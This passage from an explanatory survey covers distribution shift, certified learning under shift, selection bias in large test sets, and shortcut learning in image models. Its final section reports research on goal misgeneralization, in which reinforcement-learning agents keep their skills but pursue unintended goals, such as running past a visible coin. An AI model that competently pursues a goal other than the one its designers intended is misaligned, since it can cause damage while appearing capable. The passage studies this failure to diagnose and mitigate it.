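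Their proof again uses two worlds with the same source data and the same deployment inputs. In both worlds, some inputs in a region B belong to a certain class. In only one world, the class also includes inputs in a region A, where the model rates it as unlikely. A method without deployment labels can't distinguish the two worlds, so it must include the class on many lists in region A. In the world where no inputs in region A belong to the class, this makes the lists longer on average than necessary, and more unlabeled inputs don't shorten them.

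Han and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or some other stated link between source and deployment. Without such a link, the remedy is to label deployment examples. With ten classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence overall, their procedure needs at least 57 labeled deployment examples of each class before it can leave that class off any list of possible classes. After that, halving the error in a class's cutoff score takes about four times as many labels.

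### Learners that certify or decline

The impossibility theorems apply to algorithms that must always produce a rule. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, allowed the algorithm to decline. It receives labeled source examples and unlabeled deployment inputs, and either rejects or accepts and outputs a rule. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

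- **Soundness:** if the algorithm accepts, the deployment error of its rule is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the algorithm accepts.

Without the second condition, an algorithm could satisfy the first by rejecting everything.

An algorithm can certify low deployment error without any deployment labels in some cases. Suppose the right answer is known to be yes above some cutoff and no below it, and the source data include a no at 40.1 and a yes at 40.3. Only the inputs between those two values are in doubt. The algorithm measures the share of deployment inputs that fall in that gap and accepts if it is safely below ε. The distribution of the other inputs doesn't matter.

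The same method works for halfspaces, which classify inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on, if the boundary passes through the origin. For general halfspaces, the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially with the number of input variables, so Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan combined it with moment matching. The algorithm compares averages, such as the mean of each variable and the mean product of each pair, between the deployment sample and the source distribution. If any differ noticeably, it rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the source labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its rule.

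Moment matching works when the true rule lies between two polynomials at every possible input and the average gap between those polynomials is small in the source. The average of each polynomial depends only on moments that the algorithm has compared. If these moments match, the average gap is also small in deployment, and the true rule still lies between the two polynomials.

The method assumes that the source inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian, but it assumes nothing about the deployment inputs. The basic version also assumes that a single rule in the class is correct on every source and deployment case, so λ is 0.

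The method avoids the two-worlds argument by setting λ to 0, which assumes that world A is impossible. On the street, only a cutoff of 1999 or higher agrees with the survey, so if the right rule is a cutoff, at most one even house floods and the insurer can safely accept. But if the insurer is in world A anyway, the certificate gives an error bound of 0.1% for a rule that is wrong about nearly every house.

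A more general version allows λ to be above 0 and certifies that the error is at most a constant times λ, plus ε. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. In world A, where λ is 99.9%, this certificate would be true but uninformative. It would be informative in world B, but the insurer cannot tell which kind of certificate it has.

Later work has reduced the constant. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, brought the certified error close to λ plus the lowest source error of any rule in the class. Stavropoulos removed the source-error term. Suppose the best rule is wrong 10% of the time and nothing shifts, so that λ is 20%. The earlier guarantee allowed an error of 30%, while Stavropoulos's allows 20%. Stavropoulos's algorithm looks for a rule whose disagreement with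 each candidate in H, measured on the deployment inputs, is no more than that candidate's source error plus ε. It can check this without deployment labels, but any error rate derived from the result still depends on λ.

### Which rules the certificates cover

Researchers have extended the method from halfspaces to several other classes. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) covers networks that predict a number instead of a yes or no. It assumes some limit on how extreme the deployment answers can be, and proves that such a limit is necessary. For algorithms that may decline individual inputs, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduces the running time for learning DNF formulas, which output yes if an input matches any condition on a list.

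The table gives a selection. d is the number of inputs, and O(·) leaves out constant factors.

| Rules covered | Source inputs | Running time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave (a family that includes Gaussians) | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | Klivans and colleagues (2024) |
| All halfspaces, if λ = 0 | Gaussian | d^O(log(1/ε)) | Klivans and colleagues (2024) |
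| Decision trees of size s | Independent coin flips | d^O(log(s/ε)) | Klivans and colleagues (2024) |
| Networks with one hidden layer of S-shaped units | Bounded, with a condition on their moments | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) |
| DNF formulas with s conditions, at a fixed error | Independent coin flips | d^O(log² s) | Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) |

These results are far from certifying a model that reads chest scans. Pixel values are neither Gaussian nor independent random bits, and although the 2025 results extend to deeper networks, the running times grow very quickly with depth. Even halfspaces take a long time to learn under the stricter guarantee that drops the lowest source error. Stavropoulos proved that, with Gaussian source inputs, a broad family of algorithms needs a running time of at least d to a power proportional to 1/ε to meet this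 guarantee. With 100 inputs and a power of 10, that is 10²⁰ steps.

Certifying a rule can also take much more time than learning it. For monotone rules, where switching an input on can never change a yes to a no, ordinary learning algorithms take time roughly exponential in the square root of d. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved that any algorithm that certifies its rule under shift needs time exponential in d.

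The completeness condition is weak in practice because deployment inputs never have exactly the source distribution. An algorithm could meet the condition and still reject every harmless change in distribution. The 2024 work by Chandrasekaran and colleagues includes algorithms that must accept a wide range of deployment distributions, including some that look quite unlike the source. The 2026 filtering method can be adapted to accept whenever the two distributions are close.

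Declining individual inputs is often more useful than declining a whole deployment. A hospital would rather send 5% of its scans to a radiologist than switch the model off. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that an efficient algorithm for either task can be converted into an efficient algorithm for the other, if both have to work for any source distribution. An algorithm that rejects a deployment has in effect told a sample of deployment inputs apart from a sample of training inputs, and that ability can be turned into a weak test for single inputs. Repeating the process divides the inputs into regions. The new algorithm declines inputs in regions that occur mostly in deployment, and uses a certified rule in regions where the original algorithm accepts.

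Declining individual inputs was already known to be hard when the source distribution is arbitrary, so the equivalence means that certifying whole deployments must be hard too, even for halfspaces. An efficient method would also make it possible to learn DNF formulas efficiently, which researchers widely believe to be impossible. Efficient methods therefore seem to need assumptions about the source, such as Gaussian inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoid these assumptions for halfspaces by letting the algorithm choose inputs and request their labels before it sees the deployment data. Their algorithm runs efficiently whatever the source and deployment distributions are, but it still assumes that one halfspace gives the right answers in both.

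An engineer who can get labels for randomly chosen deployment cases needs neither assumption. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the deployment distribution, and 185 labeled cases are enough to estimate a finished model's accuracy there to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

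## Why a large test set does not stand in for the population

Engineers test a model on some cases to estimate its accuracy on all the cases people will use it for, much as pollsters question some voters to learn about all of them. A poll with a huge number of responses can still be wrong if some kinds of people respond more readily than others. Likewise, a large test set can give a wrong estimate of accuracy if some kinds of cases are more likely to be included than others.

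### A formula for the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error of a survey average. Take a population of N cases, of which an engineer has tested n, and let f = n/N be the tested fraction. Let G be 1 for each case the model gets right and 0 for each case it gets wrong. Let R be 1 for each case in the test set and 0 for every other case. Then

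test accuracy − population accuracy = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Over the population, σ is the standard deviation of G, and ρ is the correlation between R and G. If the population accuracy is A, then σ = √(A(1 − A)). The correlation is positive if the cases the model gets right were more likely to enter the test set than the cases it gets wrong.

Test accuracy is the average of R × G over the population, divided by the average of R, which is f. Subtracting the average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. This covariance is the correlation of R and G times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula, which holds however the engineer obtained the test cases.

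Suppose hospitals will use the chest-scan model on a million scans, and an engineer tests it on 100,000 of them. The true accuracy is 80% and ρ is 0.05. Then √(0.9/0.1) is 3 and σ is 0.4, so the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.4, or 0.06, and the test score is 86%.

| | All scans | Test set | Share tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 800,000 | 86,000 | 10.75% |
| Model wrong | 200,000 | 14,000 | 7% |
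| Total | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |

A test set of 100,000 archived scans could overstate a classifier's accuracy on the wider population by 6 percentage points if blurred scans are harder to classify and hospitals archive a smaller share of them than of clear scans. For 100,000 independent draws from the population, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. An engineer who applied that margin to the archived scans would be very confident in an accuracy estimate that is 6 points too high.

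Meng also calculates an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen cases that would give the same typical error. It is about f / ((1 − f)ρ²), which here is 400/9, or about 44. An engineer who tested 50 randomly chosen scans would typically get a slightly smaller error than the one who tested 100,000.

Random sampling works because it keeps ρ close to zero. In a random sample from a million cases, ρ is typically about 0.001 in either direction, so a ρ of 0.05 is fifty times the typical size. Meng points out that this ratio grows with the square root of the population if ρ stays fixed, but ρ can change. If there were ten million scans and the model's correct cases were still about 1.5 times as likely as its incorrect ones to enter a test set of 100,000, ρ would fall to 0.015 and the score would still be 86%. Doubling the test set with the same selection bias would also leave the score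 at 86%.

### Surveys checked against the truth

Calculating ρ requires the true average, which becomes public after an election. Meng used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 Americans in 2016, and kept the 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters. Meng compared their answers with the results in each state and found a ρ of about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump and close to zero for supporting Hillary Clinton.

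Meng then applied this ρ of −0.005 to a hypothetical pool of all the polls taken before the election, which by a rough guess might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Their responses would give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 random responses. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.06 points, but the real margin would be about 5 points. In a tied race, a very small difference in response rates would be enough to cause this, with 0.95% of Trump's supporters answering and 1.05% of everyone else.

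*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Responses | Whom it invited | Overestimate, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Households with a known phone number or email address | 14 points |
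| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | A panel recruited from randomly chosen postal addresses | 4 points |

A large test set can give a misleading estimate of accuracy on the population if its examples are not representative, because collecting more examples in the same way does not remove the bias. "Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake" (2021) documents this problem in surveys. It compared three surveys' estimates of the share of US adults vaccinated against COVID-19 with official figures. The largest, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week, but in April 2021 its weekly estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The smallest survey collected about 1,000 responses per wave, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

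Weighting did not solve the problem. The Facebook survey's weights ignored education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. But the Census survey weighted by education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. An engineer who reweights test cases by age or scanner type faces the same risk, because the cases may also differ from the population in ways that nobody recorded.

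### What a biased sample is still good for

The designers of the Facebook survey objected to the conclusion that their data were nearly worthless. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) agree that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they had built it to detect trends and compare places. They estimated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer, to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did.

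Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) found a similar contrast in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. In India, the same survey's roughly 25,000 weekly responses were only as informative as a random sample of 2 for estimating the share of adults vaccinated, but as informative as a random sample of 1,922 for estimating how much that share had changed since the previous survey period. In the United States, the equivalent sample sizes were 15 and 10,113. A bias that stays the same from week to week cancels when one week's estimate is subtracted from the next.

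Bias can also cancel when two models are compared on the same test set. If both scores are 6 points too high, the difference between them is still correct. The formula applies to this comparison too, with G replaced by the first model's result on each case minus the second's. But the bias doesn't cancel if only one of the models relies on a feature that is common in the test set and rare elsewhere.

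Reinhart and Tibshirani also note that Meng's formula assumes truthful answers. For a test set, the equivalent assumption is that the labels are correct. If some labels are wrong, the formula treats the resulting error as selection error.

### Why the sample cannot reveal its own bias

The engineer in the worked example cannot calculate ρ from the 100,000 tested scans, because R = 1 for all of them and a correlation with a constant is undefined. If ρ could be calculated from the sample, the engineer could use the formula to find the true accuracy without looking at another scan.

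The engineer knows only that the model was right on 86,000 test scans and wrong on 14,000. If it is wrong on all 900,000 other scans in the population, its population accuracy is 8.6%, and if it is right on all of them, 98.6%. The test results are the same in both cases.

Survey research can suggest how large ρ might be. In *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) treated 1.5 million Californian census-survey records as a population and simulated surveys that people choose to join, with bias matched to levels documented in real surveys of this kind. A sample of about 74,000 was about as informative as 255 random responses in a favorable setting, 64 in a typical one and 7 in an extreme one. Whether a given test set resembles any of these settings is a matter of judgment.

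### How much of the population an engineer has to know

If a population already exists, a model's accuracy on it can be verified with a probability sample, in which every member had a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the engineer picks 2,000 of the million scans by lottery and doctors label them all, the typical error in the accuracy estimate is 0.9 percentage points, and it would be the same if the 2,000 came from a billion scans. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it well.

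Some scans can have a higher chance of being picked than others. The hospital could pick scans of patients under 40 at ten times the usual rate, to get enough of them, and then give each a tenth of the usual weight in the overall average.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends probability sampling for tests of AI systems. Evaluators can grade a random sample of tasks, whereas pollsters can't make everyone they sample answer. The paper also simulates biased selection, in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be graded. With 5% of the responses graded, the correlation between selection and the measured outcome was 0.029 in size. By Meng's formula, a 5% sample with that correlation is about as informative as 63 randomly chosen responses, however many responses it contains. Prediction-powered inference,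 which supplements human labels with a model's predictions, doesn't remove this bias.

Random sampling requires a set of cases to draw from, such as a hospital's complete archive, and a label for every case drawn. If doctors can't establish the diagnosis for a fifth of the chosen scans, and those are the difficult ones, the selection bias returns. Meng compares a 1% random survey to which only 60% of people respond with administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records give the more accurate average unless their ρ is more than 26 times as large as the survey's. Size therefore does help when a dataset covers most of the population, but few test sets do.

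An engineer with both a large biased test set and a small random one can combine them. Kawano and colleagues describe two main approaches. One estimates each case's chance of entering the large set and weights it accordingly. The other learns to predict the outcome from recorded characteristics and applies the predictions to the population. Some methods use both and give the right answer in large samples if either part is correct, but the recorded characteristics must still account for the selection.

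A random sample of this year's scans does not cover future cases, because next year's scans had no chance of being selected. The engineer can verify today's accuracy without testing every scan. But even testing all million, so that f = 1 and the error was exactly zero, would only give the accuracy on those million and would not guarantee next year's. The practical answer is to keep sampling and labeling new cases as they arrive.

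### Image collections

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) applies Meng's formula to test sets of images. Researchers usually choose a list of categories, such as cats and ships, and fill each one from search engines or with their own photographs. Statisticians call this quota sampling. It controls how many images each category has, but not which images of cats are chosen. An image that isn't online also has no chance of being selected through a search engine.

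A random sample is sometimes possible. For example, one could collect every X-ray taken at a hospital over a year and, if X-rays there change little from year to year, treat the collection as a random sample of that hospital's X-rays. Applying the accuracy measured on it to nearby hospitals requires also assuming that their X-rays follow the same distribution.

The paper claims that, with a correlation of 0.1, one would have to test half of all possible images to get a typical error of 5 points. This overstates the problem. With the variance the paper assumes, a correlation of 0.1 is mathematically impossible unless the test set holds at least about 1% of the population, which the paper takes to be perhaps 10²⁰ images. For any realistic test set the correlation must be far smaller, and the error depends on how strongly the collection favors easy images. The paper is right that collecting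 more images in the same way will not reduce this error.

Goldman and Tsotsos limit their argument to uses where someone must show that the failure rate is below a set threshold. Some of these thresholds are so low that even testing on a random sample would be impractical. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million cases, an engineer would need about 300 million random cases with no failures. Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of relying on accuracy.

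### Data that users leave behind

Many large datasets are by-products of what people do online. Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, calls this passive data collection and asks whether such data can ever validate a model. For example, a film site might want to predict how every user would rate every film, but it has ratings only for films that users chose to watch, often because the site recommended them. A few popular films have many ratings, and most have very few.

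Nickel simplifies the problem by assuming that a few basic patterns of taste, mixed in different proportions for each user, can reproduce the complete table. If k patterns are enough, the table has rank k. When a user has rated fewer than k films, those ratings are too few to determine the user's k proportions, so many complete tables fit the ratings perfectly but disagree about the films the user hasn't rated.

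The theorem is stated precisely in terms of the k-core, the largest group of users and films in which each has at least k ratings from within the group. If some users or films are outside the k-core and all tables that fit are equally likely, then no estimate calculated from the ratings has any chance of falling within a fixed margin of the model's true error over the whole table. This includes estimates that reweight the data to correct for selection.

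Nickel calculates an upper limit on the share of users for whom validation is possible when ratings are distributed like those in Book-Crossing, a dataset of book ratings. The limit is 100% at rank 8, 58.8% at rank 10, 11.3% at rank 20 and 0.2% at rank 100.

Nickel also fitted 100 different tables of rank 50 to MovieLens 100k, a standard set of 100,000 film ratings. All of them matched the known ratings almost exactly, but on the missing ratings the median gap between two tables was 23% to 49% of the range of values, depending on the pair. The problem also affects some groups of users more than others. At rank 60, validation would be possible for 67% of the users who gave their occupation as technician but only 14% of the homemakers.

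Collecting more data of the same kind is not a realistic way to cover rare items. In one of Nickel's examples, a site with ten million items would need to collect at least 2 × 10²¹ observations, on average, before a randomly chosen item appeared. Nickel argues that testing a language model's knowledge of facts has the same problem, because people write a lot about a few subjects and little about most.

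This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that every table that fits is equally likely, although someone who knows about films would find many of them absurd. The second is that every pairing of user and film matters equally. A site that only wants to predict ratings for films people will choose to watch has an easier task, and Nickel accepts that validation is possible in that case if the data come from the same distribution.

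Nickel proposes collecting data deliberately, starting with the users and films that have too few ratings, and involving many people because no single organization could afford the work. Validating predictions for every user and film would be expensive, but the site could estimate one overall average much more cheaply by picking a few hundred user-film pairs at random and paying those users to watch and rate the films.

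### Whether there is a true distribution

So far, this section has treated the population as a finite collection of cases. Machine-learning theory usually assumes instead that cases come from an underlying probability distribution, the P(x, y) of the earlier sections. Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* that no such distribution exists for predictions about people.

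Suppose a lender has millions of records, but only three are of people with a certain combination of very high income and other favorable attributes, and two of those three defaulted. It would be odd to call two thirds the true probability of default for such people. One more record would change the fraction to a half or three quarters. The fraction also depends on whether the lender counts ten years of records or twenty, and on which attributes it recorded.

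Höltgen and Williamson found a similar dependence in models that predict income from US census data. They trained one set of models on 2017 data and another on data from 2014 to 2017. For about 10% of people in 2018, the two predictions differed by at least 10%, though the models' overall accuracy was almost the same. If each person had one true probability, at least one prediction would have to be a poor estimate of it. They think it makes more sense to say that each prediction depends on a choice of population, which the modeler should state and defend.

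In place of a distribution they propose an urn. It holds every relevant case, past and future, and the training set is a handful drawn without replacement. They adapt a classic theorem of learning theory to this setting. Let l be the number of training cases, and suppose that at least as many cases remain in the urn. For a class of rules with VC dimension h, the share of possible draws in which any rule's error on the remaining cases differs from its training error by more than ε is less than

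9 × (2l)^h / h! × exp(−ε²l/4)

With 100,000 training cases, a VC dimension of 10 and an ε of 10 percentage points, the share of draws is below 10⁻⁶¹. The theorem is stated in terms of counts of draws, without using probability.

The result is reassuring only if the draw was typical. Taking every case before a certain date is one particular draw, and if people's circumstances change over time, it may be one of the rare bad ones. The urn model therefore still assumes that the future will resemble the past, but the assumption is now a claim about particular groups of people, which someone can later check. Höltgen and Williamson accept that distributions are a useful idealization for stable devices such as roulette wheels. Their objection doesn't affect Meng's formula, which doesn't use a distribution.

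### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Evaluations of language models often leave the population unstated. A benchmark score could describe only the benchmark's fixed set of questions or a larger set that they represent. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper in February 2026 as AI 800-3.

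The difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy matters most for the margin of error. Suppose a language model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and would give the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. If the 200 questions are a random draw from a much larger set, its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on that larger set, is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, because another draw might have been easier or harder.

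Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the usual margin-of-error formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could then say which model did better on these questions, but not which would do better on similar ones.

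They also fitted a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. It gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower margins, but required more assumptions. The estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. This could be because different questions are hard for people and for language models, or because the labels were poor.

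The margins of error for generalized accuracy treat the benchmark's questions as a random draw from a larger set, which statisticians call a superpopulation. In Meng's terms, this assumes that ρ is no larger than random sampling would make it. But people usually write or select a benchmark's questions, and there is no list of all similar questions to draw from. If they prefer questions with short answers that are easy to grade, and most users ask for something else, a longer benchmark by the same people will have a narrower margin of error, but its score will be no closer to the model's accuracy for those users.

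## Controlled experiments: shifts made on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of a shift by building two datasets that differ in one known way, training a model on one, and scoring it on both. If accuracy drops on the second, they know the cause. But they also choose the size of the difference, so the drop does not predict how much accuracy a model will lose in ordinary use.

### Colors and backgrounds as shortcuts

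A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) added one to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that used only the digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Then they colored every image red or green. The color matched the label for 80% of images in one training set and 90% in another, but for only 10% in the test set.

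| Model | Training sets | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on colored images | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained on the same images in gray | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Rule that uses only color | 85% | 10% |
| Best rule that uses only shape | 75% | 75% |

The gray images are the control. Without color, the network loses almost no accuracy on the test set, so color must have caused the fall to 17.1%.

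On a random split of the training data, the color rule would be 85% accurate and the shape rule 75%, so an engineer would rightly conclude that color works better on such images. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) replaces each image with two bits, one for shape and one for color. Ordinary training still picks a rule that is wrong 90% of the time once the colors reverse, so the complexity of images does not cause the failure.

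Whether the shortcut does harm depends on the population. The shape rule is 75% accurate, and the color rule's accuracy is r, the share of deployment cases in which color matches the label. The color rule is better whenever r is above 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues set r to 10%, but an engineer has to find out what r is in deployment.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a more natural-looking shortcut by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of landbirds had land. ResNet-50, a standard image network, was trained on these images and classified 97.3% of new images correctly when the four combinations of bird and background were as common as in training, but only 60.0% on the combination with the lowest accuracy.

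Such a failure barely changes the overall score. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%) showed a waterbird on land, so a model could misclassify every such bird and still score 98.8%. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either, because the network had in effect memorized the exceptions and classified every training image correctly, including the waterbirds on land. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same pattern, with networks that were often perfect on rare groups in training but consistently poor on new examples of them.

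Exceptions in the training data help somewhat. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) repeated the bird experiment and found 64.9% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background when 95% of the training backgrounds matched the birds. When all of them matched, accuracy was 46.4%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

Sagawa and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in unaltered data. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. A network trained to recognize blond hair was right on 94.8% of new images overall but only 41.1% in its worst group. In a language task where contradictory sentence pairs often contain words such as "never", a network scored 82.5% overall and 65.7% in its worst group.

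### Models that tie on the standard test

Some shortcuts raise test scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carry information that may not otherwise be visible in the photograph, so a model that ignored them would have scored lower.

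They focus on training procedures they call underspecified, which can return many models that score equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere, just as sin x and |sin x| match on the crests of sin x but differ in its troughs. To look for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection.

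They then ran stress tests, which check a model's behavior under a specific change. ImageNet-C adds artificial corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, here at the highest intensity. ObjectNet has new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
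| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The averages and standard deviations show that corruption hurts every copy, but some much more than others. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would typically differ by half a percentage point on clean images and 11 points on pixelated ones.

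The clean score does not help an engineer pick a good copy. D'Amour and colleagues found no statistically clear correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on any of the corruptions they compared. This is compatible with the strong correlations in *Accuracy on the Line*, which compares many different models. The copies' scores on the standard test are within half a point of one another, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a small range.

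Models with similar accuracy on a stress test can also disagree on many individual answers. ResNet copies varied little in their ObjectNet scores, but two copies gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

In the medical case, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. On images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data, the networks varied more in how well they ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones than they did on the standard test. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference in spread (p = 0.007).

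Two of these networks also had almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed frequencies, so a clinic with the fifth camera could refer different numbers of patients depending on the network's random seed.

A similar experiment with ten skin-condition classifiers gave weaker evidence. For one skin type, accuracy varied more between copies than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but the researchers call this result exploratory.

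### Agents that stay competent but pursue the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment, such as a video game, and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. After a shift, the agent may be just as good at moving around but go to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

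They counted it as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it reached the end of the level but missed the coin.

A success rate alone can hide the second kind. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.1% of them, but a simple program that always moved right and sometimes jumped collected it in 55.5%. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

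Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order, and in training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered around obstacles as well as before, but it followed the bot and was penalized repeatedly. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the penalties it had just received.

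An agent that pursues the wrong goal can do a lot of damage if it keeps its skills, whereas an agent that has lost its skills mostly achieves nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model could do the intended task in the new setting. They test this by asking whether a little extra training would be enough for the model to do it.

In one experiment, researchers gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was. Every sample dialogue had included at least one question.

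Shah and colleagues use "goal" to describe behavior and do not require the model to represent a goal internally. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. They tried using that state to decide when the agent should ask a supervisor for help, but the agent asked only after it had gone wrong.

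The reward was correct throughout these experiments, but in the training levels "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear in training was quite large.

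Adding the right variety is easy for someone who already suspects that the coin's position is the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates the search for that variety by favoring training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, and reports that this helps. Armstrong and colleagues instead used a proprietary algorithm to derive two candidate goals from unlabeled new levels, and had a person choose between them. After that one answer and some further training, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels.

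Nobody knows how common such failures are outside the laboratory. Shah and colleagues say many of their examples provide little evidence of this because they designed those examples to fail. They suggest varying features that stay fixed during training, one after another, and counting how many of these changes cause an agent to pursue the wrong goal.

### Importance weighting and worst-group training

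Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization, pools all the training examples and minimizes the average error. This can favor a rule that fails badly in some places. In an example from *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025), one rule has an error of 30% everywhere, while another has an error of 0% in half of all places and 50% in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second rule because its average error is 25%.

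Importance weighting, which Shimodaira analyzed for covariate shift, multiplies the error on each training example by how common that kind of example is in the target population relative to the training data. If all four combinations of bird and background are equally common in the target population, each image of a waterbird on land gets a weight of 25% / 1.2%, or about 21.

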